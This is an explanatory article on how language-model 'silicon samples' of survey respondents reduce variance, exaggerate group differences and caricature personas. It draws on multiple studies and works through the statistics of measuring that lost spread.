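# Homogenization, Caricature and Flattened Variance in Simulated Human Responses

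## What does it mean to simulate a population, and how can its spread go wrong?

A language model is a computer program that learns from very large amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Given a description of a person and a survey question, it can produce an answer that such a person might give. Social scientists, market researchers and political campaigns now generate thousands of these answers at a time and use them in place of answers from real people. Such a collection is called a silicon sample or synthetic sample, and a single answer given in the role of one described person is called a simulated respondent.

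The averages of simulated samples are often close to the real ones, but their spread is less reliable. People who share an age, a party and a home town still disagree, but their simulated versions disagree much less. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) calls it a consistent finding that simulated samples have too little variance and flatten or caricature groups. This is a serious fault in a survey, since many surveys aim to find out how many people dissent and who they are.

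### How a simulated sample is made

The procedure starts with a persona, a description of a person that goes into the prompt (the text a user gives the model). Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built theirs from the European Social Survey, using 500 real respondents from each of 28 countries. Each persona lists 31 facts about one respondent, including country, age, gender, years of schooling, health, how the household copes on its income, and 21 ratings of personal values such as following traditions or having a good time. The list is followed by an instruction to answer as this person, one question with its permitted answers, and a request to return one of those answers and nothing else. The model returns a few words, and a script converts them into a number. Each call starts with no record of earlier ones. The 14,000 personas and 15 questions required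 210,000 calls to each of two models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Because every persona is based on a real person, every simulated answer can be compared with a human one.

The same prompt can produce different answers because the model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and the software draws one at random. A setting called temperature adjusts these probabilities before the draw. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the model gives "agree" a probability of 60% and "disagree" 40% for some persona, a hundred repetitions at temperature 1 yield about 60 agreements. At 0.5 they yield about 69. At 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so all hundred answers are "agree". Suchecki and Florès ran Gemini at 0, where nearly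 all the variety in a sample has to come from differences between personas. They could not choose a temperature for GPT-5-mini, because OpenAI's GPT-5 reasoning models don't let users set one.

The probabilities depend on the model's training, which runs in stages. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it continues a persona roughly as the documents in its training data might have continued. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on example answers, so that it follows instructions instead of just extending them. Preference fine-tuning usually comes next. People, or other models standing in for them, judge which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the preferred one more probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does this with a reward model, a second model trained on the judgments to score answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains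 on the judged pairs directly.

Most chatbots have been through both kinds of fine-tuning, which can narrow the range of their answers. Developers also build in guardrails against inflammatory statements, as Li, Li and Qiu (2025) note in *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man*, so an opinion common in the population may never appear in the simulation. To separate the effects of each stage, a researcher needs versions of the same model from every stage. Ziaei (2026) uses the Tulu 3 family in *The Limits of Simulated Societies* because its supervised and preference-tuned versions are available, along with the Llama 3.1 base model they were trained from.

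### Where the practice came from and who uses it

*Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) introduced the term "silicon sampling" and reported the first large test of the method. The researchers used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey of US voters. For each survey respondent, they wrote a short first-person backstory that gave race, gender, age, ideology, party and other details. The backstory ended with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for", and the researchers recorded the probability that the model gave to each candidate's name.

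The method answers an obvious objection, that people who write on the internet are no cross-section of voters. In symbols:

P(vote) = Σ P(vote | backstory) × P(backstory)

The sum runs over all backstories. Argyle and colleagues took the second factor from the survey and used the model only to estimate the first. This approach works if the model has the right pattern of opinion for each kind of person. They called this property algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social background in the model mirror those in human groups. They proposed four criteria for it. Readers should be unable to tell the model's answers from human ones, and should be able to infer the backstory from the answer. The answer should follow naturally from the backstory, and the links between ideas, demographics and behaviour should match those in human data.

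GPT-3 did well on the averages. Its average probability of a vote for Mitt Romney in 2012 was 39.1%, against 40.4% in the survey, and for Donald Trump in 2016 it was 43.2%, against 47.7%. Its predictions matched individual votes in 85% to 89% of cases, depending on the year. Among pure independents, whose backstories contain the least information about how they would vote, agreement was only 53% to 62%, little better than chance. To compare individual votes, Argyle and colleagues also had to count any probability above one half as a Republican vote. This rounding makes little difference for strong partisans, but it turns a hundred personas with a 60% chance each of voting Republican into a hundred Republican votes, when about forty would be expected to vote the other way.

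Later work did not need individual records. *Random Silicon Sampling* (Sun, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used only the overall shares of each race, age group, party and other attributes in the ANES, and drew each attribute of an invented respondent from its own distribution. Separate draws ignore the correlations between attributes, so they pair, say, Republican loyalty with liberal ideology more often than the two occur together in real people. The vote total was still close. Joe Biden's 2020 share across ten such samples, simulated with GPT-3.5, ranged from 56.6% to 58.0%, against 58.9% among the real respondents. Personas copied from those respondents produced a less accurate 55.6%, so the vote total is a weak test of whether simulated people resemble real ones.

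Commercial use has still grown quickly. The startup Aaru assembles thousands of simulated people, each with an assigned age, income and postcode. Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder’s sales pitch to clients*, names EY, Accenture, McDonald's and Bayer among its clients and investors. According to *AI polls are fake polls*, Aaru also feeds its simulated people news they would likely read, and a competitor, Electric Twin, adds its customers' own data about the audience. The polling company Gallup is working with the firm Simile to test richer personas, built from in-depth interviews with about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel. Marlar and Ritter, in *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, rule out using the results for Gallup's published population estimates. However, as Tangermann recounts in *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*, the news site Axios quoted Aaru's figures as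 a poll of American adults and later had to add an editor's note.

### Two kinds of spread

Variance is the average squared distance of answers from their mean, and the standard deviation (SD) is its square root. When a population consists of groups, the variance splits exactly into two parts, by a rule called the law of total variance:

total variance = average within-group variance + variance of the group averages

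A person's deviation from the overall mean is their deviation from their group's mean plus the group mean's deviation from the overall mean. When this sum is squared and averaged across people, the cross terms cancel because the deviations from each group's own mean sum to zero.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Two equally large groups rate a policy from 0 to 100, first as real people and then in simulation.

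| | People | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Group means | 40 and 60 | 30 and 70 |
| SD within each group | 20 | 5 |
| Within-group variance | 400 | 25 |
| Variance of the group averages | 100 | 400 |
| Total variance | 500 | 425 |
| Total SD | 22.4 | 20.6 |

The simulation doubles the gap between the groups, from 20 points to 40, and removes nearly all the disagreement within them. An analyst who checked only the overall mean (50 in both columns) and the total SD would still accept it.

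Real data can show much the same pattern. Suchecki and Florès used a regression on all 31 persona attributes instead of the two groups. Averaged over the fifteen questions, Gemini's answers had 87% of the human variance, but it was divided differently. The persona predicted variance equal to 61.7% of the human total in Gemini's answers, compared with 19.2% in real people's. The variance it did not predict was about 26% of the human total for Gemini and 81% for real people.

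When answers are yes or no, checking the total variance adds nothing to checking the average. If a share p of the population says yes, the total variance is p(1 − p), so a simulation with the right share also has the right total variance. Two equal-sized districts have the same total variance whether each splits 50–50 or they vote unanimously for opposite sides. Roytburg reports that Aaru's simulation of New York's mayoral primary came within 2,000 votes of the final count. That result tests the average but doesn't show whether simulated neighbours disagreed with each other as real neighbours do.

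### Four distortions and a summary of two of them

Variance compression means that simulated answers vary less than the human answers they stand for. In the example, it happens within the groups, where the variance falls from 400 to 25. Li and colleagues say that if 80% of a group hold one belief and 20% another, repeated runs of a faithful simulation should split 80 to 20. They call the shortfall in minority opinions homogenization. A homogenized simulation can still reproduce the typical answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes a task in which people's choices of a number cluster at 33, 50 and 66; the model reproduced those peaks but gave other numbers far less often than people did. The extreme case is mode collapse, where a model gives its most probable answer nearly every time. The missing answers may be the important ones for a political campaign.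 Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, interviewed in Karpas's *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026), points out that language models are poor at reproducing outliers, and that outliers sway other people.

Exaggerated group differences are a separate error, and either error can occur alone. With the true means of 40 and 60 but a within-group SD of 5, the total SD would drop to 11.2, which would be easy to notice. With means of 30 and 70 and the true within-group SD of 20, it would rise to 28.3. The errors are hard to detect from the total SD in the example because they offset each other. In *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a Pew Research Center report, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found both tendencies in synthetic respondents, which overstated differences between demographic subgroups and made some answers look nearly universal.

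Together, the two errors cause over-determination, in which the persona predicts the simulated answer far better than it predicts the real person's. In the example, group membership accounts for 20% of the variance among real people (100 of 500) and 94% in the simulation (400 of 425).

Caricature and misportrayal concern the content of answers, so variances cannot be used to detect them. Suppose a survey asks city and country dwellers for a few sentences on school funding. A simulated country dweller who talks mostly about tractors and the harvest is a caricature, because details that signal the persona have displaced the topic. To detect misportrayal, a researcher collects answers from country dwellers and from city dwellers who try to write as if they lived in the country. If the simulated answers resemble the city dwellers' imitations more than the country dwellers' own answers, the model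 misportrays the group. This can happen even when the answers stay on topic and the accompanying ratings have exactly the right mean and SD, because the reasons given can still be those an outsider would imagine.

### Measuring the spread

The variance ratio is the simulated variance divided by the human variance on the same question, so a ratio of 1 means the two match. The result depends on whether it is computed over the whole population or within groups. In the two-group example, the ratio is 0.85 over the whole population and 0.06 within the groups. Some papers divide standard deviations instead, which makes the loss look smaller. Ziaei uses this method and warns that a ratio of 0.5 keeps half the standard deviation but only a quarter of the variance. The most accurate model in that study had a ratio of 0.5.

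Entropy measures how evenly answers are distributed over the options. If a share p of respondents picks an option, that option contributes −p log₂ p, and the sum over all options is the entropy in bits. A 50–50 split has an entropy of 1 bit, an 80–20 split 0.72, and unanimity 0. Entropy works for answers with no natural order, such as a choice among political parties, because it ignores how far apart the options are.

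Wasserstein distance compares two whole distributions. It is the smallest average distance that the simulated answers would have to move along the scale to reproduce the human ones. On a rating scale, as in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026), it has a short formula:

W = Σ |F_human(k) − F_model(k)|

Here F(k) is the share of answers at point k or below, and the sum runs over the points of the scale. Santurkar and colleagues were early to use this measure in the field, applying it to 1,498 Pew survey questions in 2023, according to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026).

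A second invented example shows why one measure is rarely enough. Half of the people answer 2 on a five-point scale and half answer 4. The mean is 3, the variance is 1 and the entropy is 1 bit.

| Simulated answers | Mean | Variance ratio | Entropy | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All answer 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 bits | 1 |
| Half answer 3, half answer 5 | 4 | 1 | 1 bit | 1 |
| Half answer 1, half answer 5 | 3 | 4 | 1 bit | 1 |

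The Wasserstein distance can be the same for a simulation that has lost all disagreement, one that has shifted everyone upwards and one that has pushed people to the extremes. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) therefore splits the gap between the distributions into a difference in means and a difference in spread. *Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) objects that the distance also assumes the steps between answers are meaningful. Without a baseline, it is hard to tell whether a raw value is large or small. One reasonable baseline is the distance between two random halves of the human sample, since a simulation doesn't need to match people more closely than one half matches the other.

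All of these comparisons require simulated respondents who differ as the real ones do. Asking one fixed persona the same question a thousand times shows how variable the model is for that description. A single unchanging description leaves out most of the differences between people, so *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) does not compare this variance with a population's. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) treats the model, the temperature and the amount of demographic detail as set-up decisions that can each alter the fit to human data, so a variance ratio describes a particular set-up as much as it describes a model.

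## How much less do simulated respondents vary than real ones?

Most later work on this question starts from a comparison that political scientists published in 2024. They took 7,530 people who had answered the American National Election Studies in 2016 or 2020 and wrote a persona for each that gave their age, race, gender, marital status, education, income, ideology, party, voter registration and interest in politics. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered as each persona 30 times. It rated how warmly the persona felt towards sixteen groups, including the two parties, Muslims, Christians, immigrants and women, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). This produced about 3.6 million ratings.

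Every simulated mean fell within one standard deviation of the real one, and the groups came out in nearly the same order from coldest to warmest. But one standard deviation is a generous margin, about 20 points on these questions. The simulated ratings also varied much less than the real ones, especially for racial and religious groups, even though they included randomness from the model's sampling, which should have increased their spread.

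The errors were larger when the sample was split by party. Simulated Democrats felt warmer towards liberals and colder towards conservatives than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Republicans were also too extreme. The simulation therefore made Americans look more hostile to each other than they are.

The team then ran 22 regressions, covering eleven of the sixteen groups in each of the two survey years, to estimate how each personal attribute relates to the ratings when the others are held constant. Of the coefficients from simulated data, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those had the opposite sign. So for about 15% of all coefficients, a researcher would have reported a relationship in the wrong direction, for example that older people feel warmer towards some group when they feel colder. The team considered this an easy test because the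 survey is American and well known, and was conducted before the model's training data ends.

### What the missing spread does to a sample-size calculation

Argyle and colleagues had suggested using simulated samples to plan studies of real people. Planning requires an estimate of statistical power, the probability that a study will detect an effect if it exists. In 2012, partisans rated their own party 47.4 points warmer than the other party on average. The political scientists considered how many people a researcher would need to survey to show that this gap has grown since.

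For a test of one average against a fixed value, the approximate answer is:

n = [(z₁ + z₂) × SD / effect]²

z₁ is 1.96 for the usual 5% significance level, and z₂ is 2.33 for 99% power. The square of their sum is about 18.4. The other terms depend on the data.

| | Human data | Simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of the gap since 2012 (effect) | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| SD of the gap | 31.4 | 16.1 |
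| (SD / effect)² | 16.2 | 1.66 |
| People needed, by the formula | 298 | 31 |
| People needed, with a t-test | 300 | 33 |

The t-test requires about two more people because the researcher also has to estimate the SD. The simulated data therefore imply that 33 people are enough, about a ninth of the real requirement. Most of the error comes from the missing spread, which on its own cuts the required sample by a factor of 3.8. The exaggerated effect cuts it by a further factor of 2.6. A researcher who recruited 33 people would have about a 28% chance of detecting the real change, instead of the intended 99%.

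### Is it the training data?

Li and colleagues describe a study by Boelaert and colleagues (2025) that found much less variance between subpopulations in simulated responses than in human data, along with unpredictable errors. Boelaert and colleagues called this pattern machine bias. They found that it did not fit well with the explanation that the model reproduces the opinions of whoever writes most on the internet. If biased training data were the main problem, the errors should lean consistently towards particular social groups.

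This finding and the thermometer results, where the parties were too far apart, can both be true despite seeming to conflict. A model may overuse a persona's party while underusing attributes such as age or region. Party is nearly enough to predict how a persona rates the parties, but age and region are much less useful for predicting its answers to most questions.

### Giving the model more about each person

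Ten or so facts describe a person only thinly, so the missing variety could be due to missing information. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested this with digital twins, personas each built from a large file on one real person. Each file held the person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, cognitive ability, economic preferences and other topics. Answering them took about two and a half hours, and the answers filled about 128,000 characters of prompt. The researchers invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as attitudes to hiring algorithms and willingness to share a news article. GPT-4.1, playing each person's twin, then answered the same questions.

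The simulated twins varied less than the real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and the difference was statistically significant on 140. The twins also did poorly at reproducing which people gave which answers.

| What the model received | Correlation with the real person's answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 answers | 0.197 | 0.748 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.145 | 0.746 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.080 | 0.734 |
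| (Random answers, no model) | 0.001 | 0.629 |

The correlation is calculated across people, so it is high when people who score high on an outcome have twins who also score high. Accuracy is 1 minus the average distance between person and twin, as a share of the scale. By that measure, twins built from 500 of a person's answers are hardly more accurate than twins built from 14 facts about the person.

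Accuracy is also a poor measure of lost variety, because a simulator can score higher by varying less. Suppose real answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A simulator that draws its answers at random from the same distribution is off by a third of the scale on average, for an accuracy of 0.67. A simulator that answers 0.5 for everyone is off by a quarter on average, for an accuracy of 0.75. Developers who tune a simulator for accuracy will therefore tend to make its answers less varied.

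The correlations are low partly because the task is hard. Peng and colleagues also trained a standard machine-learning method, XGBoost, on real answers to the new questions from up to 650 participants. Even with the full files, its predictions correlated less than 0.29 with the answers of other participants. A well-calibrated prediction that correlates 0.29 with real answers has only 0.29 times their SD, or 8% of their variance. In a realistic sample, the other 92% has to come from random variation around the prediction. Predicting individuals therefore conflicts with simulating a population here. The twins' best correlation, 0.232, came at temperature 0, which removes the randomness a realistic population needs.

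But a lack of good predictors does not explain why the twins' answers were closer on average to the answers the model gave with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the real people's answers (0.252). They were closer still to the answers the model gave from demographic facts alone (0.132). Most of the 500 answers did little to change what the model would have said without them.

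### When a model treats one answer as correct

Some variety among people comes from ignorance and error. If 60% of people know a fact, their answers, scored 1 for right and 0 for wrong, have a variance of 0.24, but would have none if everyone knew it, as simulated people might. The twins in Peng and colleagues' studies tended to have perfect knowledge on questions with objectively correct answers, such as questions about fees and surcharges. They also didn't show the attraction effect, in which shoppers are drawn to an option when a clearly worse version of it is on offer, or the compromise effect, in which shoppers are drawn to options in the middle of a range.

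Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) found an extreme form of reduced variation in GPT-3.5, which they named the "correct answer" effect. Repeated runs gave almost identical answers to questions of political, economic and moral judgement, even though people disagree on these questions and none has a correct answer.

The twins were not always rational. They showed a strong tendency to stick with a preselected option in a classic published experiment, but not in a new experiment on the same tendency. Peng and colleagues think the published result probably leaked into the answers through the training data. A simulation may therefore look human on the famous experiments that researchers are likely to use to test it.

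### One question, asked of 31 models

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) examined 37 models newer than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1. Their human data come from 263 Lithuanian employees who answered 68 questions about work performance, work engagement and attitudes to change. Each model answered as 100 of these employees, given a profile of eleven facts about each one, including role, sector, education and how much recent changes at work had affected them.

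For the median model, the standard deviation of simulated answers was 0.55 times the human value on the performance questions and 0.47 times on the engagement questions (variance ratios of 0.30 and 0.22). About 5% of the models' answers were at the ends of the scale, compared with about 27% of people's answers. A classifier trained to tell simulated respondents from real ones did so almost perfectly for every model, but it could not distinguish real respondents from samples generated by a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical generator that copies the human answer frequencies and the correlations between questions.

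The researchers also examined responses to a single statement, "I don't like changes", in a smaller panel of 30 employees. Each of 31 models answered 20 times per person. On the five-point scale, 8 of the real employees chose 1, 13 chose 2, 8 chose 3 and one chose 4, for a mean of 2.07. gpt-5.4-mini answered 2 in 552 of its 560 draws, for a mean of 1.99. Comparing only the averages would not have revealed that the model had removed nearly all the disagreement.

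Most models kept more of the spread than that, but they gave it to the wrong people:

| Answers to "I don't like changes" | SD across people | Correlation with the same person's real answer | Correlation with how relevant the changes are to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real employees | 0.83 | 1 | −0.14 |
| Average over 31 models | 0.55 | 0.05 | −0.72 |
| gemini-3-flash | 0.95 | −0.10 | −0.94 |

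(The −0.14 comes from all 263 employees, and the model SDs are those of each persona's average over the repeats.)

The models based their answers on one line of the profile. If a persona said that recent changes had little relevance to it, the models answered as if the person disliked change, though the two are barely related among real employees. The standard deviation of gemini-3-flash's answers to this question is slightly higher than that of people's answers. However, almost all of its variation comes from the relevance line, and its answers correlate slightly negatively with those of the people it was imitating. A variance ratio near 1 is therefore weak evidence that a simulation has captured real disagreement.

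### Patients with the same total score

A sample can also vary too little because its average is wrong. If every simulated patient is severely ill, their answers crowd together at the top of the scale. *The Average Patient* (2026) removes this problem by comparing simulated and real respondents who have the same total score. The main questionnaire is the PHQ-9, which asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). The measure of variety is the expected difference between two respondents with total t, added up over the questions:

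D(t) = E[ Σ |Xₖ − X′ₖ| ]

For example, a patient who answers 1 to all nine questions and a patient who answers 3 to three of them and 0 to the rest both score 9, but a clinician would see them as very different. Their answers differ by 2 points on three questions and by 1 point on six, so their distance is 12.

Across 17 models and several questionnaires for depression, anxiety, trauma and other conditions, simulated patients varied 1.5 to 11 times less than real respondents with the same total scores. At total scores from 15 to 24 on the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, the models answered "not at all" in at most 4.5% of cases, compared with 10% to 15% for real people. At least 99% of simulated patients had all of the first eight symptoms. Many real people with the same scores sleep badly but eat normally, or the reverse.

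The researchers attribute the similarity among simulated patients to the model answering every question at the typical level for the severity it is given. If "mild" means 1 on each of the PHQ-9's nine questions, "moderate" 2 and "severe" 3, the totals will be 9, 18 and 27. The median totals were 12, 17 and 25. The usual PHQ-9 bands are 5 to 9 for mild depression and 10 to 14 for moderate, so the simulated patients with those two labels were also typically more depressed than their labels implied.

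Information theory gives a limit on how varied such patients can be. With H for entropy in bits:

H(all answers) ≤ H(persona) + Σ H(answer k, given the persona)

Simulated answers can vary only because personas differ or because individual answers are random. Naming one of four severities in the persona adds at most 2 bits of entropy. The models' answers to a single question had an average entropy of 0.29 to 0.73 bits, compared with 1.15 to 1.51 among real people with the same totals. Over nine questions, that allows for the equivalent of about 6 to 97 equally likely answer patterns from the models, compared with 1,300 to 12,500 from people.

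Longer descriptions raise the limit on how much simulated answers can vary, but the models' answers still vary less than that limit allows. A set of 400 detailed client descriptions carries up to 8.6 bits, enough for every client to answer differently. The models gave distinct answer patterns to only 43% to 68% of the clients, compared with 97% to 98% of real respondents with the same totals. That fits the result for digital twins, whose long files also had little effect.

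*The Average Patient* compares the models with university students who had been told to fake an injury for a tuition discount. On a trauma questionnaire, these students chose "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same total scores. Models playing an injured student chose it at most 0.37 times as often. The human groups were small (39 fakers and 69 injured students), but the gap is wide. It suggests that people who invent symptoms still leave some out, so imitation alone may not explain the models' uniformity.

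This uniformity makes simulated patients less useful for testing AI systems that assess mental health, which is a common use for them. In simulated interviews, patients given a real symptom profile lacked 18.8% of the first eight symptoms, while patients given only a severity level appeared to lack at most 0.3%. On the second group, a system that reported every symptom in every patient would do just as well as one that based its assessment on the patients' answers.

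### Where compression is mild

The best results come from choices between a few named options when the prompt contains a reason to prefer one. *Beyond Averages* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an unpublished Korean survey from 2010, which models are unlikely to have seen in training. People had said whether they would buy instant noodles, which of three brands they would choose and how many packs they would buy under twelve promotions. The baseline used the pooled human answers as its prediction for every promotion.

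For brand choice, five of ten models were closer to the human distribution than this baseline. The best, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, had a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.014, against 0.074 for the baseline (0 means that two distributions match). Always naming the most popular brand would have scored 0.216, so this model reproduced a good part of the minority choices.

The same models did badly on the number of packs. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most accurate, but its average Wasserstein distance from the human distribution was 1.47 packs, compared with 0.64 for the baseline. On the yes-or-no question, a small error hid a complete loss of variance. Four models answered "yes" every time, but they missed the human purchase rate by only about 5 percentage points because about 95% of people would have bought something.

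Compression was also weaker on some of the clinical questionnaires, where the factor was as low as 1.5. In the European Social Survey comparison described earlier, Gemini's answers kept 87% of the total human variance, though mostly by tying answers too closely to the persona. These results don't give a reliable rule for which questions avoid strong compression. Evidence largely from one survey about noodles suggests that questions whose named options have obvious appeal work better than those asking for open-ended quantities.

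### Have newer models reduced it?

There is little sign that newer models vary more than older ones. GPT-3.5's standard deviation was about half the human one for the partisan gap, and the median model in the 2026 Lithuanian audit was also at about half. The questions differ too much to measure a trend, but a large improvement would probably have been visible. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as digital twins but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1. *The Average Patient* found that larger models in the same family were not reliably more varied, and that none of 52 combinations of model and settings exceeded 57% of real diversity.

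The most recent comparison is *Probable but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026), a follow-up audit that adds eleven later releases, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, for a total of 47 models that write out their answers. It compared the newest release with an earlier one in each of ten product lines. The newest release was reliably less similar to the human data in five lines and reliably more similar in none. This is only indirect evidence about spread, because the distribution of answers makes up a quarter of the similarity score. The score is also too coarse to judge the best models at this sample size, because a second sample of 100 real people scored below them.

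Model updates can also change the spread, even if the researcher changes nothing. The political scientists who tested GPT-3.5 ran the same prompt in April 2023 and again in July, after OpenAI had updated the model. The coldest ratings had become warmer and the warmest somewhat cooler.

Collecting probabilities instead of single answers did help. The follow-up audit tested fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for every point on the scale. Averaged over respondents, these probabilities matched the human answer frequencies much better than single answers produced by rounding each model's expected score, so reducing a distribution to one number removes some of the variety. The probabilities still predicted individuals poorly: how often other employees chose each option predicted a person's answers better than any of the fourteen models did.

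## Why do a simulated respondent's answers follow so closely from the persona?

An instruction to answer as a described person could mean picking one person at random from everyone who fits the description and giving that person's answer, or it could mean giving the answer such people typically give. Suppose village doctors in their fifties rate their worry about climate change at 3 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5. Over a hundred answers, picking people at random would produce plenty of 2s and 4s, while giving the typical answer would produce a 3 every time.

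In symbols, a person's answer is Y = f(x) + e. Here f(x) is the average answer of everyone with description x (the conditional mean), and e is this person's deviation from it. R² is the share of the variance of Y that comes from f(x). A simulator that draws people adds a new deviation each time, so its answers have the full human variance. A simulator that predicts leaves the deviation out:

variance of the predictions = R² × human variance

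In the European Social Survey data described earlier, the 31 persona attributes explain 19.2% of the variance in real people's answers (R² = 0.192). A model that correctly predicted the average answer for each persona would therefore show less than a fifth of the human variance, without misjudging any group. It would also predict individuals' answers more accurately than a model that sampled from the answers real people with that persona give, because sampling adds random error.

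### Ordinary statistical models lose variance too

If prediction itself causes compression, non-language models should show compression too. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's 2024 election. A random forest and three language models predicted each person's answers to 14 questions from five demographic facts and the person's answers to 28 other questions. Only the random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, was trained on other respondents in the survey.

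| Method | Exact answers | SD ratio | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, demographics only | 47.0% | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Random forest | 58.3% | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% | 0.67 | 0.45 |

(The variance ratios are the squares of the published SD ratios.)

The random forest was the most accurate method but still lost about half the variance. The regression, which had the least information, lost the most. Simulated samples would therefore lose some variance with any predictor, regardless of its training.

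Two of the language models kept more variance than the random forest, but the comparison favors them because their prompts included the population's answer frequencies for each question, which show how spread out the answers should be. The extra variance also did not always match real differences between respondents. On an 11-point scale from independence to unification with China, gpt-oss had 1.24 times the human standard deviation. The language models predicted the exact answer to that question only 23% of the time on average, compared with 56% for the random forest.

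### Between a draw and a prediction

The European data show how far language models are from each of the two ideals. Suchecki and Florès fitted a regression to each set of answers and used it to predict the answers of respondents left out of the fit. The first two rows of the table are calculated from the human R², and the last two are measured. All variances and distances are shares of the human variance, averaged over the fifteen questions.

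| | Variance from the persona | Remaining variance | Total | Correlation with the matched person | Squared distance from the conditional mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful draw | 0.192 | 0.808 | 1 | 0.19 | 0.808 |
| Perfect predictor | 0.192 | 0 | 0.192 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.617 | 0.255 | 0.872 | 0.28 | 0.587 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.468 | 0.147 | 0.615 | 0.26 | 0.434 |

Both models' answers are closer to the conditional mean than real people's answers are, as one would expect from a predictor. This result depends on excluding the error in the models' average answers, as the table does. That error was about half a human standard deviation on a typical question. With it included, the models' distances are 0.829 and 0.773, hardly different from the human 0.808.

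Prediction explains why answers vary so little within personas, where Gemini has 32% of the human variance and GPT-5-mini has 18%. It does not explain the variance between personas, shown in the first column. A perfect predictor's answers would differ between personas exactly as much as the human averages do, giving a variance of 0.192. Gemini's variance between personas is 3.2 times that, and GPT-5-mini's is 2.4 times. Both models therefore exaggerate the differences between personas, even though their answers vary too little within each one.

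Correlations of 0.28 and 0.26 are a failure for a digital twin, but a low individual correlation is no evidence against a simulated population. A faithful sample would correlate even less with the people it was built from, at 0.19, because one person's answers are usually a poor predictor of another's, even when the two share a profile.

Much of the extra persona-driven variance does not follow human differences. Suchecki and Florès measured how far each model's answers move when the human conditional mean moves by one point. The average was 1.15 points for Gemini and 0.91 for GPT-5-mini, close to the correct value of 1. Calculated question by question from these slopes, the variance that follows the human pattern is about 0.32 of the total human variance for Gemini and 0.20 for GPT-5-mini, or roughly half of Gemini's persona-driven variance and two fifths of GPT-5-mini's. The rest comes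 from persona details that change the model's answers in ways they do not change people's.

### Which details drive the answers

Suchecki and Florès measured each attribute's contribution by adding the 31 attributes to the regression in many random orders and averaging how much each one improved the fit. Among people, the 21 personal values accounted for 37% of the predictable variance and country for 32%. The shares were 70% and 9% for GPT-5-mini, and 53% and 14% for Gemini.

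The models' answers depend most on whichever value resembles the question. How much a persona cares about nature accounts for 62% of the predictable variance in GPT-5-mini's answers about personal responsibility for climate change. Among people it accounts for 25%, less than country does. The line about following rules had the same effect on answers about whether obedience is the most important thing for children to learn. On that question, the persona-driven variance in both models' answers was 1.22 times the entire human variance, compared with 0.23 among people. The Lithuanian audit found a similar dependence on a single line about how relevant recent changes were to the employee.

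When nothing in the persona closely matches the question, a model can give most personas the same answer. Asked about political interest, GPT-5-mini answered "quite interested" for 89% of personas and Gemini for 80%, compared with 33% of people. A fifth of real respondents said they were "not at all interested", but the models gave that answer only 0.1% of the time. The persona-driven variance on this question was smaller than the variance among people.

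Some of the dependence on values may come from the prompt's layout. The values always came directly before the question, and the researchers tested no other order. They also used a single survey and wrote every prompt in English.

### Asking again, and removing the strongest details

Asking the model the same question several times adds little of the missing variation between individuals. Suchecki and Florès ran 1,000 of the personas through GPT-5-mini three times, and any two answers from the same persona to the same question were identical in 70.5% of cases. The variance between repeats was 0.098 of the human variance, only 12% of the 0.808 that the persona leaves unexplained among people. It is also about two thirds of GPT-5-mini's own unexplained variance of 0.147, so most of the small disagreement within personas is chance variation between runs.

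A second experiment removed the three attributes that best predicted GPT-5-mini's answers to each question. One version deleted their lines, and the other replaced their values with "not recorded".

| Persona given to GPT-5-mini | Variance from the persona | Remaining variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 attributes | 0.427 | 0.186 | 0.613 |
| Three lines deleted | 0.230 | 0.198 | 0.428 |
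| Three values "not recorded" | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.420 |

(The remaining variance is the total minus the persona's part. The figures for the full persona differ slightly from those above because this sample is smaller.)

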